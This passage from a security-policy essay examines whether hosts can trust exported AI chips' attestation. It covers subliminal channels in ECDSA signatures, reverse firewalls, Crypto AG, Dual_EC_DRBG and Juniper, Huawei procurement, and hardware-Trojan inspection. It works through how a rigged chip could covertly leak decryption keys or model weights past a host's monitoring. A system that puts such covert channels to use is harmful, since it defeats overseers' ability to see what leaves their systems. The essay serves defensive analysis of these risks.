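2. It multiplies a public point *G* on an elliptic curve by *k*, and takes *r* from the first coordinate of the result. Going from *k* to *r* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way back.
3. It computes *s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*.

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). An ordinary verifier checks it with the public key and never learns *k*. But a receiver who knows *d* can rearrange the last equation:

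*k* = *s*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

The receiver knows every value on the right-hand side, so if the chip sets *k* to a hidden message instead of picking it at random, the receiver can read the message. For example, let *n* = 23, *d* = 7 and *h* = 5, and suppose that hiding the number 10 in *k* gives *r* = 3. Then *h* + *rd* = 26, which leaves 3 when divided by 23. The inverse of 10 is 7, so *s* = 7 × 3 = 21. The receiver finds that the inverse of 21 is 11 and calculates 11 × 3 = 33, which leaves 10, the hidden message.

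With the real *n*, each signature can carry close to 384 hidden bits, or 48 characters of plain text. The chip would first encrypt the message with a key it shared with the receiver, so that *k* looked random. The host could examine every report the chip had sent and find only valid signatures. Simmons described the same manipulation in 1985 for ElGamal signatures, an ancestor of ECDSA. In *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), he called DSA, ECDSA's immediate predecessor, "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date".

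The exporter doesn't need to have kept a copy of *d*. If its firmware produces the first *k* by a secret formula that the exporter can repeat, the exporter knows *k* and can use the same equation to find the private key: *d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*. From the second report onwards, the exporter can read the full 384 bits. So the host would still have to trust the firmware even if the chip generated its keys in front of witnesses, as the treaty sensors were meant to.

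A slower method works without *d*. The chip tries different values of *k* until certain bits of *r* match the message, and an accomplice who knows which bits to look at can read them. Hiding ten bits takes about a thousand tries, and each additional bit doubles that number.

The table shows how many reports a chip would need to leak secrets of different sizes. The model in the table has 397 billion eight-bit parameters and is the one NVIDIA chose for its own B300 tests.

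| Secret | Size in bits | Reports needed at 384 bits each | Reports needed at 10 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 silos | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| An encryption key | 256 | 1 | 26 |
| A page of text (2,000 characters) | 16,000 | 42 | 1,600 |
| The model's weights | 3.18 trillion | 8.3 billion | 318 billion |

At one report a day, a single chip would take about 23 million years to leak the weights, and 100,000 chips each sending a different piece would take 226 years. A host that limits how often the verifier may request reports therefore need not worry about losing a large model this way. Without such a limit, a verifier that could query 1,000 chips every second would have the whole model in 96 days.

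The main danger is that a rigged chip could leak a decryption key in its reports. Developers often store and send models in encrypted form, and a thief who has copied the encrypted file needs only the key to open it. NVIDIA describes how a customer can release a model's decryption key to the sealed virtual machine once attestation has succeeded. The main processor then holds the key and also signs reports, so a rigged Intel or AMD chip would be better placed to steal it than a rigged GPU. Because the key arrives only after the first report, the chip would have to leak it in a later one. An ordinary thief would rarely have the encrypted file, but an intelligence agency that intercepts network traffic might.

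One signature could also easily carry short facts to the exporter, such as how large the current training run was and whether a particular model was loaded. Nobody has published evidence that an NVIDIA chip does any of this, but a well-made channel of this kind would leave no evidence in the attestation reports.

### Taking away the chip's choice

*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature method with no random choice, such as RSA. In the strict form of RSA, each report has exactly one valid signature. Hiding data in the signature would make it invalid, and the host could detect this with the public key alone.

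ECDSA also has a version without random choice, in which the chip computes *k* from its private key *d* and the report. This gives a host less protection, because nobody can confirm that the chip computed *k* this way without knowing *d*. The host can send the same challenge twice and compare the answers, but a rigged chip could store old challenges or hide data only on rare occasions. For older treaty systems that used a single secret key, Simmons describes giving the host the key right after each exchange so that it could check the messages. An attestation key can't be disclosed like this, because the chip has to keep signing with it.

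Even if a signature has no room for hidden data, the rest of the report might. Simmons's host knew in advance exactly what each message should contain, but a chip's report can hide data in temperatures, error counts or a random number that the chip selects. The chip could also send information by replying slightly early or late.

The alternative is to keep the random number but stop the chip from controlling it. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish a warden who only reads the prisoners' letters from one who also changes them, such as the postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Cryptographers call the digital equivalent a reverse firewall, a device run by the host that re-randomises each outgoing message so that it stays valid but loses anything hidden in its random numbers.

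A reverse firewall can do very little with an ordinary ECDSA signature, because only someone who knows *d* can change *k*. It can replace *s* with *n* − *s*, which is equally valid, but that removes one hidden bit at most. To remove the rest, the chip and the firewall have to choose *k* together:

1. The chip picks *k*₁ and sends the firewall the point *k*₁*G*, which does not reveal *k*₁.
2. The firewall picks its own random number *k*₂ and sends it to the chip.
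3. The chip signs with *k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂ mod *n*.
4. The firewall adds *k*₁*G* and *k*₂*G*, and checks that the sum gives the *r* in the signature. If it does, the firewall chooses at random between *s* and *n* − *s* and lets the report go.

The chip has to commit to *k*₁ before it receives *k*₂, so it can't steer *k*. An exporter who knows *d* can still recover *k*, but can't extract *k*₁ from it without *k*₂, which the host keeps. The firewall never receives *k*₁, so it can't forge the chip's signature. The output is a normal ECDSA signature that any existing verifier would accept.

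NVIDIA would have to add these steps to its firmware. There would be no need to trust the new code, because the host's own firewall would check every signature. A rigged chip could still leak a few bits at a time by reporting a false failure and starting again whenever the resulting *k* did not encode the bits to be leaked, but the host could count the failures.

The firewall also has to be able to read the reports. If software on the server encrypts them for NVIDIA first, the firewall can't check the signature inside. The host would have to put the firewall ahead of that software and then worry about the software too, because encryption uses its own random numbers.

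## How much an exporter's assurance should count

A host could strip hidden data out of a chip's signatures if NVIDIA changed its firmware to allow it. Until then, the host has only NVIDIA's assurance that the signatures contain no hidden data. Crypto AG gave its customers similar assurances for years, and they were false. That history affects how much the next exporter's assurance should count, which is a separate question from how likely it is that the exporter's chip is rigged. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps separate these questions.

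### What a denial does to the odds

Suppose a host thinks a device is 20% likely to be rigged, as if it had been drawn at random from a batch of 100 that contains 20 rigged ones. The makers of all 100 deny that there is a backdoor, the honest ones because there is none and the dishonest ones because they would otherwise lose the sale. Since every maker gives the same denial, it doesn't help the host tell a rigged device from a safe one, and the estimate stays at 20%.

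Now the host inspects the whole batch with a method that catches 30% of rigged devices and never flags an honest one. It catches six. Of the 94 devices that pass, 14 are rigged, so a device that has passed is still about 15% likely to be rigged. As a formula, where *E* is the evidence:

P(rigged | *E*) = P(*E* | rigged) × P(rigged) ÷ [P(*E* | rigged) × P(rigged) + P(*E* | honest) × P(honest)]

For the inspection, this gives 0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.149. Evidence changes the estimate only if rigged and honest devices would produce it at different rates.

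| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the device is honest | Chance if it is rigged | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial that any exporter would give | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| A clean inspection that catches 30% of rigged devices | 100% | 70% | 15% |
| A denial so specific that half of dishonest exporters would avoid it | 100% | 50% | 11% |
| A clean inspection that catches 90% of rigged devices | 100% | 10% | 2% |

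A method that cannot detect a weakened cipher will miss it every time. Repeating the weaker inspection five times would bring the estimate down to 4% only if each attempt had an independent chance of finding the fault.

Crypto AG's history belongs in the third column. The company called the *Baltimore Sun*'s accurate report "pure invention", which shows that a dishonest exporter will deny everything firmly and in public, so a host should learn almost nothing from such a denial. The host's estimate should stay at 20%. To raise it, the host needs some reason to think that this particular exporter resembles Crypto AG.

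The host would learn more from a refusal to deny than from a denial. If 1% of honest exporters and 5% of dishonest ones would refuse, a refusal would raise the host's estimate that the exporter is dishonest from 20% to 56%. Dishonest exporters therefore have a good reason to issue the denial.

The 20% is a judgement. Nobody knows what share of exported hardware is rigged, because the public record contains only exposed cases. One host might reasonably start at 2% and another at 40%. The weaker inspection would lower these estimates to 1.4% and 32%, which would hardly narrow the hosts' disagreement.

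### When a promise costs something to break

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. It can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a host and NVIDIA both want an honest data centre's location check to give the right answer, so the host can probably believe NVIDIA's advice on setting it up. Cheap talk isn't informative when a dishonest speaker would gain by being believed, as with a denial of a backdoor.

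A costly signal is something that only an honest exporter can afford to do. Suppose an exporter signs a contract to pay a penalty *L* if anybody finds a backdoor in its chips. Let *p* be the chance that somebody finds an existing backdoor, and *B* what the backdoor is worth to the exporter. A dishonest exporter will refuse to sign if *pL* is greater than *B*. With a penalty of $10 billion and a 30% chance of discovery, signing would cost it $3 billion on average. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the average cost falls to $100 million, and a government that wanted the backdoor could secretly repay the company. So even with a large penalty, somebody still has to be able to find the backdoor.

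Even a sincere promise may not last. NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and never will, but it cannot control what a future Congress will require. Economists call this a commitment problem, because whoever makes the promise cannot bind those who will later have the power to break it. A government has the same problem, since its successor can repeal a law or withdraw from an agreement.

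If, for illustration, there is a 3% chance each year that the exporter's government will order a harmful firmware update, the chance over five years is 14%. A host that inspected the chip and still saw a 15% chance that it was rigged would then face a 27% chance of having a rigged chip at some point in those five years. Inspecting the chip today does not reduce the risk from later updates.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper's false assurance

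People suspected the NSA of rigging two sets of numbers in American cryptographic standards. The first belonged to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a standard that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2006. Devices use such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the output can often work out the keys.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study of how one company used the generator, sets out the weakness. The device holds a secret number *s*, and the standard supplies two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step the device computes *sQ* and outputs most of its first coordinate. It also computes *sP*, which gives it the next secret number. Now suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person can reconstruct *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

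*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

Someone who knows *d* can multiply the output by it to get the next secret, and then calculate all the later output. Remainders after division by 23 can stand in for the points. Let *Q* = 4 and *d* = 7, so that *P* = 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves 5. If the secret is 3, the output is 3 × 4 = 12 and the next secret is 3 × 5 = 15. Somebody who sees the 12 and knows *d* can calculate 7 × 12 = 84, which also leaves 15. Anybody could find *d* with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do so on the real curve. Whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and used it to calculate one point from the other.

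In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out, but they could not show that anyone knew *d*. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, drawing on Snowden's documents, strongly implied that the NSA had designed the generator to be vulnerable. NIST withdrew its recommendation, but when it formally removed the generator from the standard, it still referred only to "concerns that it might contain a weakness" (NIST, 2015). Many cryptographers are blunter. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states as fact that the NSA put in a backdoor.

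Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC_DRBG to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. After the 2013 revelations, it assured customers that they were safe because it used its own *Q* instead of the standard one and passed the output through a second generator before using it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* shows that both statements were wrong. The second generator never ran, because another part of the program had already set its loop counter to the final value. And an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* in the source code in 2012, so the firewalls Juniper was shipping when it gave this assurance used the intruder's *Q*.

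To test the attack, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed a *Q* for which they knew *d*, and decrypted single connections to it. The attack needs at least 26 bytes of a random value that the device sends unencrypted at the start of each connection. Juniper had also lengthened that value from 20 bytes to 32 in 2008, which made the attack possible. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes.

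Juniper announced the intrusion in December 2015. In 2021, Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* reported former employees' accounts that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual_EC_DRBG. It also attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document.

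Sixteen members of Congress had earlier asked Juniper Networks how the algorithm got into its products. *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, noted that Juniper had still not publicly accounted for the incident more than four years after the announcement. Bill Foster, one of the sixteen, now wants chips to need a licence before they will run.

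Juniper may have believed what it told customers in 2013. If so, an honest exporter unaware of a backdoor will give the same assurance as a dishonest one that knows about it, so a host cannot rely on the assurance even if it trusts the exporter completely. The case should also worry a host that does not mind American spying because, if Bloomberg's sources are right, hackers linked to China took over an American-designed weakness by changing one number.

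### How the curve seeds were cleared

The second set of numbers came with the elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000 for ECDSA, the signature method. A chip that signs its reports with 384-bit ECDSA normally uses one of these curves, P-384. The standard derives part of each curve by putting a "seed" through a hash function. This stopped the designers from choosing a curve directly, but they could have tried seed after seed until one produced a curve with a weakness known only to them. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

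The best available story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in 2023, and that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original sentence.

Many specialists already thought the curves were safe. In 2015 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that everyone else had missed for 15 years. But two years later Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone free to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds could have aimed for a hypothetical small class of weak curves. Dual_EC_DRBG made such suspicions reasonable, and they persisted because the explanation was still missing. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that doubt of this kind "chips away at trust".

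In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using its AI model Claude, found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda wrote a separate program to check the result and published it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). When drand48 is started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed for P-256, the curve that Juniper used. A seed is 160 bits long, which is too long for the match to be a coincidence.

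The result also limits how much the NSA could have cheated by choosing a convenient time. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Valsorda generously allows the agency a choice of 16 candidate curves for each second, which makes 2³⁰ options. Bernstein and Lange assumed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. The published curves skip about half of the candidates that appear valid, and nobody has explained why, but the allowance of 16 more than covers this.

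The joke-sentence story was an innocent explanation, apparently sincere but wrong. Anyone who tested it by hashing likely sentences would have failed, and might have become more suspicious. The correct explanation settled the matter because a sceptic in Beijing or Tehran can run the program and get the same seeds without trusting the NSA, Anthropic or Valsorda. But this took 26 years, and it depended on the disputed choice coming down to a few short numbers. No single calculation could clear a whole GPU in this way.

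### How far chipmakers differ from Crypto AG

NVIDIA is probably less likely to rig its products than Crypto AG was. Crypto AG was a small firm that sold little besides encryption equipment. Its secret owners had bought it to read its customers' messages, and they could cover its losses. NVIDIA is a huge listed company whose shareholders want profits, and most of its customers buy its chips to do calculations. If somebody exposed a backdoor in one product, foreign buyers might distrust all of them. The damage to NVIDIA's reputation would therefore act like the penalty *L*, and it would probably exceed any sum a host could write into a contract.

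But customers can punish an exporter only if they can buy elsewhere. NVIDIA's dominance of the market gives it a lot to lose, but also means that many of its customers would have trouble leaving after a scandal. Iran resumed buying from Crypto AG almost immediately after a far worse scandal. Juniper was also a listed company with a reputation to protect, yet its firewalls contained Dual_EC_DRBG. The threat to a company's reputation also doesn't protect a host when the company is forced to alter its product or doesn't know that someone else has. A government may order a change in secret, and the NSA tampered with Cisco's routers without Cisco's help.

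American companies can challenge an order before independent courts, which Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, says a Chinese company cannot do. This ability distinguishes them from Huawei, but it helps a foreign host only if the company chooses to fight, and the host might never hear about the order.

Outside researchers are another safeguard. Crypto AG's customers had nobody independent to consult, whereas academics and security firms publish studies of NVIDIA's hardware. Juniper's history suggests that outside researchers can take years to find a flaw. Anyone who owned one of its firewalls could extract the software, and an accredited laboratory had certified it, but the flaw in the second generator remained from 2008 until after Juniper's announcement in 2015. Even then, several experienced researchers who knew that the routine probably contained a bug failed to spot the loop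 counter. Outside scrutiny makes discovery more likely, but a host should not assume that a flaw will be found while the server is still in use.

Attestation also differs from Crypto AG's rigging because the exporter announces it. The host knows that reports leave the building, can count them and can object to their contents. But a disclosed mechanism can still make an attacker's work easier. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* observes that adding secret access to an ordinary program usually takes many conspicuous changes, while Juniper's intruder only had to replace a constant and a self-test's expected value. An attacker could misuse a reporting system with similarly small changes if it already has keys, a network connection and a remote operator.

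A host that finds these differences persuasive might start at 5% instead of 20%. The weaker inspection would then lower that to about 3.6%. NVIDIA's denial would still not change either figure.

### Why states buy from suppliers they distrust

A host can be right to buy from a supplier that it thinks is fairly likely to be spying. Suppose a government thinks that one supplier is 30% likely to pass its data to a distant power, and that another is 5% likely to pass it to a hostile neighbour. If the distant power could do 10 units of damage with the data and the neighbour could do 100, the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3 from the first supplier and 0.05 × 100 = 5 from the second. Even before it considers the price, the government should choose the first supplier, although it trusts that supplier less.

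Price has mattered a great deal to Huawei's customers. Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* analysed 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Projects tended to go to countries with large markets, demand for cheap telecoms and previous Chinese aid. Whether a country was a democracy made no clear difference. The data end before the 5G bans, so they show who bought from Huawei when the political consequences were smaller.

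Huawei built an estimated 70% of Africa's 4G networks. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) considers choosing Huawei rational at the time, because Chinese suppliers built faster and offered financing that Western competitors would not match. Some African buyers stayed with Huawei even after specific allegations. In early 2018, reports accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters, where Huawei had supplied equipment, configured the servers and trained the staff. According to *After Allegations of Spying, African Union Renews Huawei Alliance*, the organisation's leaders denied the allegations and later strengthened their ties with the company. Their denial is also weak evidence, because admitting the reports were true would have embarrassed them.

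*The US Way or Huawei?*, by Christie et al., is the broadest comparison of 5G decisions. It covers 70 of the world's largest economies, excluding the United States and China, and uses news reports to place each on a four-point scale by its position on 15 October 2021. Eighteen countries fully accepted Huawei, six fully rejected it, and 23 fell into each of the two middle groups. Christie et al. then tested whether these positions were associated with a country's power and its distance from China, its military ties to the United States, or its trade with either country.

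Military ties to the United States predicted the decisions best. The table gives the model's estimates for countries at the two extremes of each measure.

| Measure | Chance of full acceptance | Chance of full rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest US troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most US troops | 5% | 25% |
| No arms imports from the US | 31% | 4% |
| Highest share of arms imports from the US | 8% | 18% |
| Not a US ally | 41% | 2% |
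| US ally | 20% | 6% |

Trade had little effect, except that countries that imported more from China were somewhat more accepting of Huawei. Distance from Beijing had no effect. Larger economies and bigger military spenders were more likely to reject Huawei, which complicates the main result because the researchers tested military ties in a separate model that left out economic size. Some of the apparent effect of American troops may therefore be an effect of having a larger economy.

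*Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* (Krolikowski and Hall, 2023) looks more closely at Japan, Britain and Germany, which all depended on the United States for intelligence, feared Chinese economic retaliation, and had no domestic company that could immediately replace Huawei. All three restricted Huawei but avoided clearly announcing that they had chosen to. Japan brought in rules in December 2018 that kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, while Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said the goal was not to exclude any specific firm. Britain blamed American sanctions, and Germany split the decision into a series of smaller ones. Australia announced its ban openly and suffered Chinese trade retaliation.

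European policy has become stricter since 2021. By March 2026, 26 of the 30 countries surveyed in Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) had a framework for dealing with high-risk suppliers, although Croatia's was still a proposal. The exceptions were Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary and Switzerland. But a framework does not guarantee a ban. In May the European Commission again had to recommend that member states keep Huawei and ZTE out of their networks, six years after its first attempt, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026).

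These studies make the 5G exclusions weaker evidence about Huawei's equipment. If a government's decision depends heavily on its alliance with Washington, a third country can learn little from its ban about whether the equipment is dangerous. Similarly, a purchase of American chips is poor evidence that the buyer believes the exporter's assurances, because a state that relies on American troops may accept attestation since it cannot risk a quarrel.

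Ordinary Europeans were wary of both China and the United States. In a survey of 11 European countries by CEIAS, a Central European research institute, 32% of respondents approved of working with Chinese companies on 5G, with approval ranging from 19% in Sweden to 51% in Spain. Two-thirds supported cooperation within Europe, but no more than half approved of working with American companies. Those who opposed cooperation with China mostly cited political distrust, and cybersecurity mattered less to them.

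The Gulf monarchies do not fit the pattern that Christie and colleagues found. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman are partners of the United States, but all five were among the 18 countries that accepted Huawei fully. *Huawei, controversial in the West, is going strong in the Gulf* (El Massassi, 2021), a report for the news agency AFP, described them as investing heavily in technology to make their economies less dependent on oil. Four years later, Emirati and Saudi companies were also willing to accept American security and reporting requirements to get NVIDIA's chips. The two countries may be buying networks from China and chips from the United States to avoid depending entirely on either, or Huawei may simply have offered the best deal on networks and NVIDIA the best chips.

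## What a host could check for itself

A host that must buy from a supplier it distrusts can replace some of the supplier's promises with its own checks. It can examine the silicon, insist on a root of trust with a published design, filter the messages that leave the building, or help build the reporting device. It could start filtering today with ordinary network equipment, but the other checks need the exporter's help or do not yet work on anything as large as a GPU.

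### Comparing a chip with its design

Engineers build most digital circuits from standard cells, small blocks that each perform one simple logical operation. An attacker at the factory could add a few cells to a chip or replace some with others. Engineers call such a change a hardware Trojan.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison et al., 2023) tested whether comparing photographs of chips with their design files could reveal such changes. Team member Thorben Moos had designed chips for his doctorate, so the researchers had both the files and the finished chips. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files, in ten places for each of four chips. His colleagues then looked for the mismatches without knowing where they were.

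The team milled and etched away the back of each chip, ruining it, to expose the layer that holds the cells. They then photographed that layer with an electron microscope. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for smaller features. The table gives the results Puschner and colleagues reported.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
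|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports finding 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. Someone would have to check each of the 517 false alarms, but that would take only a few days. Dirt caused some of them, because a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

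All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, and the team hoped better microscopes and software would catch them. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same pictures to test whether image quality was the problem. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to cancel out noise, then compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots.

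Their method found all 40 changes, but they also discovered pairs of cells that do different jobs and have identical patterns of dots, usually because one cell's output is the opposite of the other's. The 28 nm chip's cell library had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none. A sharper picture of the same layer would not distinguish them. In a simulated design, swapping a handful of these lookalikes switched off a small processor's protection of privileged data. Dorschel and colleagues expect newer generations to be worse, though they studied only one 28 nm library.

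Barring the nine lookalike cell types from the 28 nm design avoided the problem and made the chip only 0.013% larger and its timing 0.047% worse. But only the chip's designer can do this, and only before manufacture.

Both studies assume that the original design contains no backdoor, but a host that distrusts the exporter can't assume that. Comparing a GPU with NVIDIA's design file could reveal tampering by the factory, but if NVIDIA had designed the backdoor itself, the file and the chip would match. The host would also need the file, which is among NVIDIA's most valuable secrets.

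### Imaging something the size of a GPU

Puschner's team took 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of a 28 nm chip. A Blackwell GPU has roughly 1,600 square millimetres of processor silicon, so at that rate one microscope would need nearly seven years to photograph it, and a hundred microscopes would need almost a month. The actual time would be longer because the GPU's features are much finer than those of a 28 nm chip.

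X-rays can image the inside of a chip without destroying it. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes a method that fires an intense beam from a particle accelerator at many overlapping spots and computes a three-dimensional image from the way the rays scatter. When Levi and Aeppli deliberately put a small flaw into a design file, the mismatch with the image was obvious. Imaging a patch 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 19 nanometres took 60 hours, so a square centimetre would take about 430 years. They hope that improved sources will eventually supply 10,000 times as many X-rays. If the time fell in proportion, a square centimetre would take 16 days.

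A Swiss-led team has since improved the resolution a great deal, reaching 4 nm in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* reports that the technique can show the structure of individual transistors in AMD processors made at 7 nm. But the sample for the record image was less than 5 micrometres across, and the team had to cut it out of a chip, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgraded X-ray source could in theory cut to one (Physics Today, *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, 2024). Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who hold the record, still wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods "lack the necessary throughput for large-scale microchip inspection".

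Few host states have a particle accelerator suitable for imaging chips. For the rest, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) finds "no great options" for quick, non-destructive, in-house imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nm. The laboratory instrument it describes took just over ten hours to image a small part of a chip from the old 130 nm generation, with a volume about that of a cube 11 micrometres wide.

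The package around the silicon can also hide tampering. AI accelerators usually sit beside their memory on a shared base full of fine wiring. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) shows that factory X-ray inspection cannot adequately resolve some of that wiring.

Coarser methods can still rule out some kinds of tampering. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a modified microscope camera can image a bare chip through its back. Hardware designer Andrew Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) applies this to the Baochip-1x, a mostly open-source 22 nm chip that he helped design. Infrared shows blocks of memory, though not single cells, so Huang could check that the number of blocks matched the published source code.

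Without this check, an attacker could hide several kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence of commands. Huang estimates that the check would limit a determined attacker to a few dozen bytes. That would leave very little room for malicious code, but enough for a 256-bit encryption key, which needs only 32 bytes. A host can't run this check on a GPU because it has no published design to compare the chip with. It could still photograph many GPUs of the same model and look for any that differ.

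### How many chips to destroy

Close inspection destroys a chip, so a host has to inspect a sample and use the rest. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) calls for a "cut-and-choose" procedure, in which the buyer waits until after delivery to choose which chips to destroy, so the seller can't keep altered chips out of the sample.

If a share *f* of the chips is altered and the host destroys *n* at random, the chance that it misses every altered chip is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are altered and the host destroys 300, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At an assumed price of $40,000 a chip, the host would spend $12 million to be about 95% sure of catching at least one altered chip.

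This assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they spot only half, as happened with the replaced cells at 28 nm, the chance of missing them all rises to 22%. An exporter could also alter fewer chips. If it altered one in a thousand, inspectors who destroyed 300 would miss all the altered chips 74% of the time, and the host would have to destroy about 3,000 to bring that chance back down to 5%. A spy who wanted one ministry's decryption key might need to alter only the few chips going to that ministry.

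If a flaw is in the shared design, every chip has it, so opening 300 chips reveals no more than opening one. The host can find the flaw only if the examiner can recognise it. Crypto AG's customers all had the rigged circuits in their own machines. The German experts had them too, but could not work out how the NSA was breaking the H-460.

For AI chips, sampling would make most sense for a limited target, such as the root of trust. A host could realistically photograph a square millimetre or two of each destroyed GPU if the exporter told it where to look and what it should see.

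### Opening the root of trust

Caliptra is one of two projects that publish the design of a root of trust. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA set it up in 2022 as a block that chipmakers can build into their own processors. Writing for Microsoft, Bryankel (2025) says in *Caliptra 2.1* that each release comes with its code, documentation and test results, and that outside firms check the design mathematically. The complete block has 1,640,145 logic gates. That is about the size of the 28 nm chip that Puschner's team photographed in 36 hours, although that chip was measured in cells, which are not quite the same unit as gates. A root of trust is therefore small enough to inspect, even though a GPU is not.

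OpenTitan is a separate security chip that Google developed with the non-profit lowRISC and other partners. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks on sale now contain it and that it should reach Google's data centres later in the year. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first version, but the licence lets others make it, so a host state could in principle order its own from a factory it trusted.

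OpenTitan also lets a buyer take ownership of the chip and decide when to update its code. NVIDIA's customers have no such right.

If the maker publishes its designs, the host's cryptographers can look for weak algorithms, unexplained constants and random numbers that the chip could use to hide data. Cryptographers could have checked Crypto AG's ciphers this way, which is why the agencies did not want customers to see them. If the maker also publishes the firmware's source code and the build is reproducible, the host can compile the code and compute the reference value *m*\* itself instead of accepting the manufacturer's. Huawei took years to achieve reproducible builds.

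The host still has to establish that the chip it received matches the design it read. In their talk *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, Huang and his co-presenters call open hardware "precisely as trustworthy as closed source hardware". The published design shows what the designer intended, but somebody can change the chip before delivery. A rigged root of trust could report the expected *m*\* while running other code.

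Unlike a closed design, an open one gives inspectors something to compare the chip with, as Huang's infrared check shows, but somebody still has to make the comparison. The Caliptra specification, which the industry group CHIPS Alliance publishes, puts the way manufacturers turn the design into silicon "explicitly out of scope". Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes thorough tests on production chips, in which a German laboratory tried to extract keys and used lasers to induce faults. These tests measured how well the chip resists an attacker who has physical possession of it. The laboratory does not report comparing the silicon with the published design.

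Even a perfect open root of trust would cover only part of an accelerator. It could not detect a Trojan elsewhere on the chip, and the host would still have to trust the GPU's other firmware and the factory that installed the secret key. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, an open root of trust, but attestation on its Blackwell GPUs still depends on closed NVIDIA firmware. Bryankel reports that Caliptra is widely adopted but does not name an AI accelerator that contains it.

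### Controlling the exits

A host can control what data leaves the building without understanding the chip. It can put the GPU servers on a network with no direct route to the internet and send all attestation traffic through a gateway computer that its own engineers build and run. The gateway would let through reports in one fixed format, at agreed times, and drop everything else.

Ideally each report would contain only the chip's identity, the verifier's random number, the hash of the firmware and a signature. The gateway knows the correct values of the first three in advance, so it can reject a report if any of them is wrong. Hidden data could then fit only in the signature. It could hold up to 384 bits of hidden data, unless NVIDIA adopts a signing method that lets the host remove them.

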